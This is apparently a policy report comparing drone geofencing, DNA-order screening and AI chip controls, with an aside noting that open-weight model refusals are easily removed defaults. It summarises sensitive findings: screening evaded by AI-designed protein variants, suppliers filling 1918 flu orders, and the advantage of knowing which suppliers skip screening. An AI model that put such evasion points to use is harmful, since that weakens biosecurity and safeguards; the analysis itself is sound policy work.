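Governments have mostly let people buy drones and limited how they fly them, partly through safeguards built into the drone, whereas the US government tried to restrict who could get strong encryption. Owners can modify a drone or build one from parts, so the history of drones gives some idea of how long a built-in safeguard lasts after the sale.

| Instrument | How it works | Main weakness |
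|---|---|---|
| Geofencing | Software compares the drone's GPS position with a map and keeps it out of set areas | The maker can withdraw it |
| Registration | Owners give the regulator their names | Criminals have no reason to register |
| Remote ID | The drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio | Only nearby receivers pick it up, and many drones don't broadcast |
| Pilot rules | Pilots stay below 400 feet, keep the drone in sight and get approval near airports | Police rarely find violators |
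| Import restrictions | Certain models can't enter the market | People keep the drones they own |
| Counter-drone powers | Officers may take control of a drone or capture it | Trained people and equipment have to be on the spot |

### DJI's geofence

DJI, a Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few rules for drones. In January 2015 an off-duty government employee lost control of a DJI Phantom, which crashed on the White House grounds. Within days the company announced an update to keep its drones out of central Washington. Later that year Fortune (2015) reported that DJI described the limit as a default. The drone would not enter a restricted area, but customers with verified accounts could unlock some locations. A proposal in Congress to make geofencing mandatory stalled.

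On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its US no-fly zones with warnings, as it had announced (DJI, 2025). Pilots now see an alert but can ignore it and keep flying. DJI had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier. It argued that regulators had never required the limit and that it delayed legitimate work. A pilot with instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review, even in an emergency. DJI also said there was no evidence of increased risk from the European change, but it gave no figures.

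So nobody had to defeat the geofence to end it. DJI had added the limit voluntarily and removed it with a software update.

The geofence had many gaps while it was in place. Four days before the change, a DJI Mini hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, inside a temporary no-fly zone, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. The system needed an internet connection to receive temporary restrictions. The pilot, who had wanted to look at the fire, later pleaded guilty.

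*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers drone flights recorded in Indiana and Florida between November 2023 and November 2024, when the geofence was still in force. DJI models dominated the sample. Over a fifth of the activity took place above 400 feet. Around three airports, the researchers checked the FAA's automated system for an approval matching each flight, and found one for 53% of flights at Daytona Beach, 32% at Terre Haute and 19% at Columbus, Indiana. Some of the other pilots may have had another kind of permission. One flight, which the researchers called suspect, started at a fast-food restaurant and passed over a federal prison and a county jail.

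The geofence blocked only some areas, and nobody counted the flights it prevented, so these figures don't show that it was useless. Wallace and colleagues predicted that incursions would rise once it was gone.

### Airport sightings

The FAA recorded 238 drone sightings in 2014 and more than 650 in 2015 by early August. It now receives more than 100 reports near airports each month, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. Magill (2026) found in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* that reports rose from 320 in the first quarter of 2026 to 601 in the second. The second quarter of 2025 had 617, and most of the 2026 increase is seasonal, since people fly drones more in warm weather.

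Comparing the same season across years tests the prediction better. The FAA counted 327 sightings in the first quarter of 2024, 411 a year later, when the geofence had just ended, and 320 in the first quarter of 2026. The rise in 2025 fits the prediction, but the fall in 2026 doesn't. Meanwhile, legal flying was growing, with automated approvals up 9.2% in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace.

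Sightings are weak evidence because most are unconfirmed, and a wave of reported mystery drones over New Jersey in late 2024 probably made people more likely to report what they saw. Still, there is no sign of a large, lasting jump, possibly because a warning is enough to deter most careless pilots, who don't want to fly near an airliner.

### Gatwick

A single suspected drone can cause major disruption. On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick Airport reported drones near the runway. The airport stayed shut for most of the next 33 hours, which disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The airline easyJet alone estimated its losses at £15 million. Police arrested a couple who were not involved and later paid them £200,000 in compensation. The police closed their investigation in September 2019 without finding a culprit. No confirmed photograph of the drone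 has appeared, and some of the reported sightings may have been of the police's own drones.

If somebody did this on purpose, they could have used a drone without a geofence. Much of the cost arose because the airport couldn't tell whether the sky was clear of drones. Better detection equipment would have helped, as would a signal identifying the police drones.

### Remote ID

Remote ID is a broadcast signal that identifies a drone in flight, which the FAA calls a digital licence plate. US rules required manufacturers to build it into new drones from September 2022 and most pilots to use it from September 2023, though the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024. Owners of older drones can attach a small broadcast module.

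By April 2025, 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to FAA figures that Wallace and colleagues cite. Combined, that is about 347,000 of 871,000 registrations, or 40%. Some of the remaining registrants are still following the rules, because their drones are unused or fly only at approved sites where the signal isn't required. But the figure leaves out anyone who never registered.

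About four-fifths of the registrations with Remote ID had it built in. Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drones, checked about 7,500 registered aircraft from four manufacturers. Where the manufacturer hadn't declared built-in Remote ID, only 0.39% of the aircraft appeared to comply by using a module. The firm suspects that many owners don't know they need one. Few people seem to add a safeguard themselves, even when the law requires it, but most keep one that comes with the product.

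The signal helps only if somebody receives it and can look up the owner. *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID. One local force thought the technology could help but didn't know how to use it. To get an owner's name, police had to ask an FAA agent, who handled requests case by case. The FAA had also dropped an early plan for drones to report over the internet, so according to GAO, only receivers near a drone could pick up its signal.

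Access has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool for looking up registrations, and in March it showed local police how to use an app that displays them. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to join and has no direct access to the FAA's data. GAO still lists two of its four recommendations as open, including one for a Department of Homeland Security app that was due in August 2025.

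DJI cited Remote ID as a reason it no longer needed to block flights. A writer for Commercial UAV News disagreed, arguing that owners of older drones probably comply less and that the technology has its own limits. The low adoption figures support that objection. Punishment is also uncertain. In one announcement, the FAA listed fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations over three years, during which it received thousands of sighting reports.

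### Armed groups and Ukraine

People who want to use a drone as a weapon don't have to keep its default settings. In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq, and during the battle for Mosul the group dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters. An American general later described a day when 70 drones were in the air. Early in 2017 the drone maker DJI added much of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly map, but the group kept flying drones.

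DJI stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other buyers. Ukraine also built its own industry, which by its government's count made more than two million drones in 2024. Many are simple attack drones that workshops assemble from commercial parts for around $500. These drones have no geofence unless the builder installs one. In Operation Spider's Web in 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from hiding places inside Russia and hit strategic bombers far from the front.

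The parts are easier to control than the finished drones, because Chinese factories make most of the motors, batteries and cameras. China began restricting exports of some drones and components in September 2023, and Ukrainian buyers reported delays and had to go through more middlemen. In October 2024, Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then limited customers to one battery per drone for several months. Evidence on prices is mostly anecdotal, but any increase was too small to stop Ukraine's output from multiplying over the same period. The restrictions slowed some companies but did not halt drone production, perhaps partly because China still wanted to sell.

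### Import restrictions in the United States

The United States has restricted drone imports because it fears espionage, attacks and dependence on foreign factories. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most wireless devices before they go on sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. Shops could still sell models that were already approved, and owners could keep flying the drones they had (FCC, 2025). The commission later exempted some drones, including those with at least 65% American components by value.

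In July 2026 the FCC proposed to go further and stop imports and sales of already approved equipment from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) pointed out that flying it would stay legal. A second proposal covered foreign "military-grade" drones, which could include any with thermal cameras or a docking station (FCC, 2026). Almost everyone who responded opposed it, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. Farmers and sheriffs were among the critics.

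Substitutes for the restricted drones appeared within months. The FCC moved to revoke approvals it had given Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. It also planned to ban several companies it suspected of selling DJI products under their own brands, as Moon (2026) reported in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*. But the FCC says that more than $4 billion has gone into American drone production and related companies since December. The restrictions may therefore achieve their industrial aim even though they leave hundreds of thousands of drones in private hands.

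### The World Cup

Someone still has to deal with drones that ignore the rules, but until December 2025 only a few federal agencies could legally bring one down. Since 2018, stadiums and other venues had requested this protection 121,000 times and received it 77 times, according to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. GAO had advised Congress to consider changing the law for airports. The SAFER SKIES Act then allowed state and local officers to bring down drones if they complete the required training.

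The 2026 World Cup was the first big test, with 78 matches in 11 American cities. The government imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). About 60 state and local officers had taken a two-week FBI course. They had roughly 90 seconds to act after detecting a drone, and shooting it down could have dropped debris on the crowd. Their equipment included interceptors that catch a drone in a net and systems that take over its controls and land it.

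The FBI detected almost 1,600 drones and seized more than 700, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Very few of the pilots seem to have meant harm. CSIS described the most likely threat as "carelessness at volume", mostly by hobbyists who wanted photographs. A company executive interviewed in The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) called unauthorised, high-risk activity "a small slice of the total".

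Host states received $250 million for this work, about $350,000 for each drone seized. But they keep the equipment, and the officers' presence may have deterred other pilots. The tournament passed without a serious drone attack, but the defences may never have faced a capable attacker. The threat was credible, since in June prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over an event at the White House.

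### What a default can do

A geofence can spare officers much of this work even if it stops few attackers. Suppose 1,000 drones a year enter restricted airspace, 950 of them flown by careless people and 50 by people who mean to be there. A geofence covers 80% of drones and works 90% of the time. If 5% of the careless pilots it blocks find another way in, and 90% of the deliberate ones do, the earlier formula gives these reductions:

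careless flights: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684

deliberate flights: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.072

In this invented example, the geofence leaves about 347 incursions, 46 of them deliberate. Officers would have about a third as many drones to check, and the share of incursions that are deliberate would rise from 5% to 13%.

The refusals that developers train into open-weight models are defaults too. Most users probably never try to remove them, so the refusals can still stop someone who asks on impulse for a fake nude of a classmate. Default settings in agent platforms can likewise prevent accidents, for example by making an agent ask before it deletes files or spends money.

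Refusals in an open-weight model are even easier to get around than DJI's geofence was. DJI could update drones that its customers already owned, whereas Moonshot can't change downloaded copies of K3. Altered models also spread more easily than altered drones, because a user with no technical skill can download a version that somebody else has altered. Someone planning to release a pathogen has a strong reason to look for such a version, so default refusals offer little protection against that person.

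Defaults also last only as long as the seller wants to keep them. A government that considers a default important could make it compulsory and give verified users quick exceptions. DJI's manual reviews were too slow for some emergency services, and Hugging Face had no such exception when US models refused to analyse a break-in it had suffered. Such a rule could also cover hosted open-weight models, but not altered copies on private machines.

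## Gene-editing kits and the screening of DNA orders

Hobbyists can buy gene-editing kits about as easily as drones, and officials have responded mainly with warnings and labels. The kits are a small part of the danger. Anyone who wanted to build a virus would need much more DNA than a kit contains, and would probably buy it from a company that makes DNA to order. Many of these companies screen their orders but others don't, so the industry is a good test of whether screening by suppliers works when some of them don't take part.

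### What a home kit can do

CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at a chosen place. A guide molecule leads a protein called Cas9 to that place, and Cas9 cuts the DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, copying in a change if it has a template. The best-known home kit comes from The Odin, the biohacker Josiah Zayner's company, and cost about $160 in 2017. It contains a harmless strain of *E. coli* bacteria, DNA that encodes Cas9 and its guide, a template, growth medium, a pipette and some tubes. After a few days' work, the edited bacteria can grow on a plate that would kill unedited ones.

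The Odin's kit works on a kitchen table because the company has already done the difficult work of choosing the gene, designing the guide and picking bacteria that take up new DNA easily. A human body is much harder to edit because the material has to get into a great many cells. In 2017, Zayner injected himself with CRISPR material to try to enlarge a muscle, with no visible result. Building a virus takes different skills, long and accurate pieces of DNA, and live cells to grow it in.

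AI may make those skills easier to learn. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. The AI models of mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but novices with AI did better than those without it on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial, and its staff, who wrote the paper, expect later models to help more. That seems likely, as the models in the trial are now well over a year old.

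### Warnings, labels and codes

In November 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers about kits for making gene therapies to use on themselves, and said that selling them was illegal. According to the FDA's *Information About Self Administration Gene Therapy*, the agency considers any use of CRISPR in humans to be gene therapy, so a seller needs its approval first. Stanford Law School's *Decoding FDA’s Statement on DIY Gene Therapies* explains that the same rule applies to any unapproved drug, and would probably apply even if the product were given away.

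The warning had little immediate effect. MIT Technology Review's *Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy* (2017) reported that within about a week, The Odin and another company, Ascendance Biomedical, said they would keep offering DNA-altering materials to the public. The Odin's bacterial kit, however, can't edit human DNA.

Since January 2020, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 180* (2019) has required sellers of gene therapy kits to state that the kits are not for self-administration. SP Foundation's *New Law Requires Not for Humans Label Added to DIY CRISPR Kits* (2019) objected that no kits for editing human DNA existed. When a reporter asked the bill's sponsor for an example of a product it would affect, she pointed to one of The Odin's kits for bacteria. A label could still discourage careless customers from using a kit on themselves, but it won't stop anyone who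 has already decided to.

In 2011, groups of amateur biologists in Europe and North America also drew up codes of ethics that committed them to safe practice and peaceful purposes. The FBI built relationships with these groups, and in 2012 it brought amateurs from several countries to a workshop in California. This outreach was cheap and sensible, and it meant that community laboratories knew whom to call about a suspicious visitor. It's hard to tell whether it prevented anything, because there were no known attacks by hobbyist biologists before or after it began.

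### How companies screen an order

DNA synthesis means building DNA from chemicals according to a sequence of letters in a computer file. In 2002 scientists in New York State made a working poliovirus this way, without any natural virus to start from. Four years later, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen their orders. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe its procedure:

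1. The company takes the customer's name, institution, address and contact details and checks the name against government lists of restricted buyers. A customer who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen also has to explain what it is for, and the company verifies that customer independently.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with a general archive of known DNA. It also compares the proteins that the DNA would produce.
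3. A human expert reviews any match. Some matches are false alarms, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.
4. The company accepts the order, asks the customer for more information or refuses. It can report a suspicious order to the police or the FBI.
5. It keeps the records for eight years, so that investigators can trace an order later.

Unlike a bank, a DNA company sees exactly what the customer is buying. IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders. Customers can improvise many laboratory supplies at home, but they cannot make long, accurate DNA there.

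IGSC members are usually estimated to make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, but market share is the wrong measure of protection because an attacker can look for a small supplier that doesn't screen orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it.

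### Two tests

In a test of companies' screening in October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered and received the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 suppliers filled the orders, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members, which means that 24 of the 25 non-members also filled them.

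The result means that participation isn't enough if the screening is poor. It doesn't show that a novice could have made the virus, because the researchers knew exactly what to order and would still have had to assemble it. According to IFP, experts also disagreed about the methods of a 2025 study that found similar weaknesses. IFP's writers helped with one unpublished test and reviewed two others, and they say these confirmed that current screening is inadequate. Outsiders can't check that claim, though there is good reason not to name the companies that failed.

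In the second test, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI could make dangerous proteins harder to recognise. Their Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used an open-source AI model to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins. They ran these through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of the variants passed undetected. The researchers then worked with the systems' makers on a software fix, after which the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported.

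Nobody made the dangerous proteins, so it's unclear how many of the variants would have worked. In an experiment IFP mentions, a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way did not reliably keep their function. The fix is encouraging because it took software updates and no new law. But it does nothing at suppliers that don't screen orders, so IFP thinks getting more companies to screen is more urgent than defending against AI-designed sequences, though it expects that to change as the models improve.

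### Why some suppliers stay out

A supplier that screens DNA orders pays the full cost of a benefit that everyone shares. Screening also delays suspicious orders, and an impatient customer may go to a competitor. Even companies committed to screening have felt this pressure. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing human reviewers with a cheaper automatic check against a fixed list, but withdrew the proposal within months after others criticised it as less thorough.

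Screening software costs little, and some of it is free, but checking customers has been expensive. In a study that IFP cites, the check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add up to between 7 and 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check to less than 2%. Some suppliers should join as checks get cheaper, but a company that sees no benefit has little reason to pay even the lower price. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon, and without good records nobody could trace such a weapon to the company that supplied the DNA.

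Several large American suppliers have asked for legislation that would bind their competitors too. On 3 June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The signatories included OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Nobel laureate David Baker.

### From guidance to law

The US government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that would require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they were screening orders. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

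The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. A supplier can no longer simply declare that it screens orders, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns against weapons of mass destruction. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must verify each supplier's screening system and will test suppliers with trial attacks. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

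Specialists mostly welcomed the policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague.

The larger gap is that the policy applies only to buyers with federal funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy reaches that person only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Many may do so because it is awkward to run separate systems for federally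 funded and other customers, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to screen.

Two bills in Congress could close the gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would cover every supplier that sells to US customers and add audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill followed on 31 August and is in committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). Both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and try again early in the next Congress.

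| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers to US customers | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
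| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | The government has made mandatory screening a priority |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening policy | Nobody | The largest companies screen voluntarily |

The European proposal has the heaviest penalties, up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). In Britain, a cost-benefit analysis cited by IFP estimated that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely the analysts think an engineered pandemic is, and nobody knows the true probability.

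American rules can also influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US buys 30 to 40% of synthetic DNA, and think US requirements could cover about half of the world's orders because foreign companies want American customers. The evidence for this influence is limited, but IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

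### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

These rules work best while a few hundred companies make DNA for everyone. A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so there is no order for a supplier to check. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* warns that such machines could disrupt the centralised market where screening happens. Few laboratories have one so far, but newer machines can make longer sequences.

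The November policy requires new machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This resembles DJI's geofence, except that the manufacturer can't choose to remove the control. Like most controls on new products, it has the weakness of exempting older ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many exempt machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it.

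This is a good time to act because there are few old machines. If each laboratory eventually has its own synthesizer, regulators will have to rely on the machines' built-in checks, and a laboratory with an old or altered machine will be outside the system. According to IFP, nobody in the world works full-time on securing these devices.

### What universal screening would change

IFP argues that screening can work well before every supplier takes part. In its model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because an attacker can easily find one that doesn't. The benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60%, and IFP aims for 80%. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than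 2% of cars carried it.

The comparison with car theft is only partly convincing. If just 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. But someone building a pathogen may need only a few orders, and one success is enough. IFP's argument also requires that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen orders and that a refused order has consequences.

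A simple calculation shows how much those two conditions matter. Suppose that suppliers that screen orders catch 90% of the dangerous ones, and that an attacker tries suppliers at random until he succeeds or the police stop him.

| Situation | Attacker gets the DNA if 80% of suppliers screen | Attacker gets the DNA if all suppliers screen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals have no consequences | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
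| Half of refusals lead to the attacker's arrest | 44% | 18% |
| Half lead to arrest, but the attacker knows who doesn't screen | 100% | 18% |

In the first row, even universal screening fails because the attacker can keep trying until a supplier makes a mistake. Reporting and shared records therefore matter as much as refusal. The last row contains the best argument for a universal mandate. While some suppliers are exempt, an attacker gains a lot by finding out which ones. The US funding rule may even help attackers do this, since scientists must be able to find out which suppliers are certified. For this reason, IFP warns against public lists of companies that screen. If every supplier had to screen, an attacker would learn little from such a list.

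Screening greatly reduces the overall risk but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example of 100 serious attempts, the chance of at least one success was 63%. If that figure assumes that all the attackers had the DNA they needed, screening lowers it to about 35% with 80% of suppliers taking part and to about 17% with all of them. The real number of attempts is probably much smaller. Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a pandemic-capable virus, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), and hardly any of them would want to. Screening is most valuable if AI increases the number of people with these skills, because screening will stop some of the newcomers who have no other source of DNA.

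Screening can't cover every route to a pathogen. Gronvall points out that people can alter DNA without having it made from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation as well. IFP considers controls on collections of live pathogens comparably important.

Universal coverage would also require international mandates. The United States has about 25% of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, the EU 11% and China 33%. American and European mandates would bind the 36% of suppliers based there, plus foreign companies that sell into those markets. They would not cover a Chinese supplier that sells only elsewhere. Large Chinese companies such as BGI already belong to the IGSC, so a Chinese mandate would require the rest of the industry to do what its largest companies say they already do. It would raise the share of suppliers bound in their home markets from 36% to 69%,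 which is probably a bigger gain than any improvement in American enforcement could bring.

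## Chips and computing power after a model is public

Screening DNA orders works because customers can't make long pieces of DNA at home. Chips might allow similar control over AI, because people can copy a model's weights but not the processors that run them, and the most advanced processors come from a handful of factories. Whether this gives governments any control over a published model depends on how much hardware its users need, which ranges from one gaming card to a data centre.

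### Four properties of computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by very few firms.

Training a frontier model has all four properties. It takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, with power and cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. A chip can do only so much work at once, so whoever controls it can keep others from using it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their performance. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

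It is harder to judge how well governments can control inference. Running a model for all its users usually takes many times more computing power than training it did, so a service with millions of customers needs data centres that a government can find. But one person with a copy of the weights may need very little hardware, and Sastry and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running such copies. A government also can't easily stop people from using graphics cards they already own. It could count the cards, but that wouldn't reveal what they were running. Only the concentration of manufacturing still fully applies, since TSMC also makes the chips for the best gaming cards, and it gives control only over future sales.

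Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance, their term for control through hardware, works less well for small deployments when a model's weights are available. They would exclude small-scale computing from it, partly to protect privacy.

### How much memory a model needs

A chip has to read a model's weights constantly while it runs, so the weights should fit in fast memory close to the processor. The space they take up is easy to estimate:

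bytes needed ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per parameter and then round the numbers to 4 bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 16 bits but only 15 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB at 4 bits, which takes a server with eight H100s. The H100 is the Nvidia data-centre chip usually used for comparison, and each has 80 GB. Kimi K3, at 1,560 GB, would need at least 20 H100s, which means three such servers.

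Running many agents at once takes more. They can share one copy of the weights, but each needs working memory for the text it is currently dealing with:

total memory ≈ copies of the model × size of the weights + agents × working memory per agent

Suppose each agent needs 1 GB of memory, which in some models of this size holds about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 32 GB card running the 30-billion-parameter model has room for 17 agents. Running 10,000 agents would take about 590 cards, costing nearly $1.5 million at 2025 prices. At full load the cards would use about 340 kilowatts, which a small industrial building could probably supply without attracting attention.

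With K3, three servers have 360 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 360 agents on the same assumption. Running 10,000 would take 28 sets of three servers, or 672 H100s. At perhaps $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $20 million. Both figures are based only on memory, and agents that all had to answer quickly could need more chips. They could also need fewer, because agents spend much of their time waiting for websites and other programs, and a good scheduler could move idle ones out of fast memory.

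### How soon a home computer catches up

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090 matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It has published no newer figure for consumer hardware. For example, its data includes EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG. EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, about the same as the 75% OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

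If that lag still held in December 2026, a gaming card could run a model comparable to the best of late 2025 or early 2026. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag is probably longer. Local models are also likely to struggle with long tasks that use many tools, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

Epoch AI put the average lag behind the frontier since January 2026 at four months for open-weight models of any size. The largest published models are closer to the frontier than those that fit on a home computer, so people who want the best published model still have to rent or buy data-centre hardware.

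*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why small developers keep matching the earlier capabilities of large ones without overtaking them. The same chip performance gets cheaper over time, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

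Combining two rates that they report shows how fast this can go. The performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together these would cut the cost of a given result by

2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6 times a year

or about 575 times in five years. Language models may have improved at a different rate, but the result is in the same range as the thousandfold fall that Kembery cited.

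Efficiency improvements let more people afford a given capability each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let large investors get more capability for the same money, which is the performance effect. Suppose one developer spends $10 million on training and another spends $1 billion. If efficiency improves tenfold, the small developer can build what used to cost $100 million, while the large one can build what would have cost $10 billion. New dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first among a few large developers. Governments can watch those developers, and defenders can use the stronger models to prepare.

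The leaders' advantage has two limits. First, once a model is good enough for a task, further improvement adds little, so having a better model doesn't help much against someone who uses an older one for a crime it can already assist. Second, a large developer can publish its model's weights, which lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it. The leaders' advantage still matters in both cases, but a government gains less by supervising the leaders alone.

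### US chip controls since 2022

The United States has made the largest attempt to control AI through hardware, trying to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to develop and run frontier models.

| Date | What the US government did | Gap or reversal |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send Nvidia's best AI chips to China | Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could sell there without one |
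| October 2023 | Extended the rule to those chips and to the top gaming card | Nvidia designed a weaker chip again, the H20 |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights | A new administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | In August it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
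| By April 2026 | Relaxed controls on the more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff | Congress was meanwhile trying to tighten the rules |
| November 2026 | Extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Small deployments need no licence |

Exporters to China had to adapt to a new rule or a reversal about twice a year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the policy inconsistent and says the changes make planning difficult for suppliers in allied countries. It also argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, built competitive models at far lower cost than its American rivals. But DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on slightly weakened Nvidia chips that the 2022 rule had allowed, so its success is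 also evidence that the rule was badly designed.

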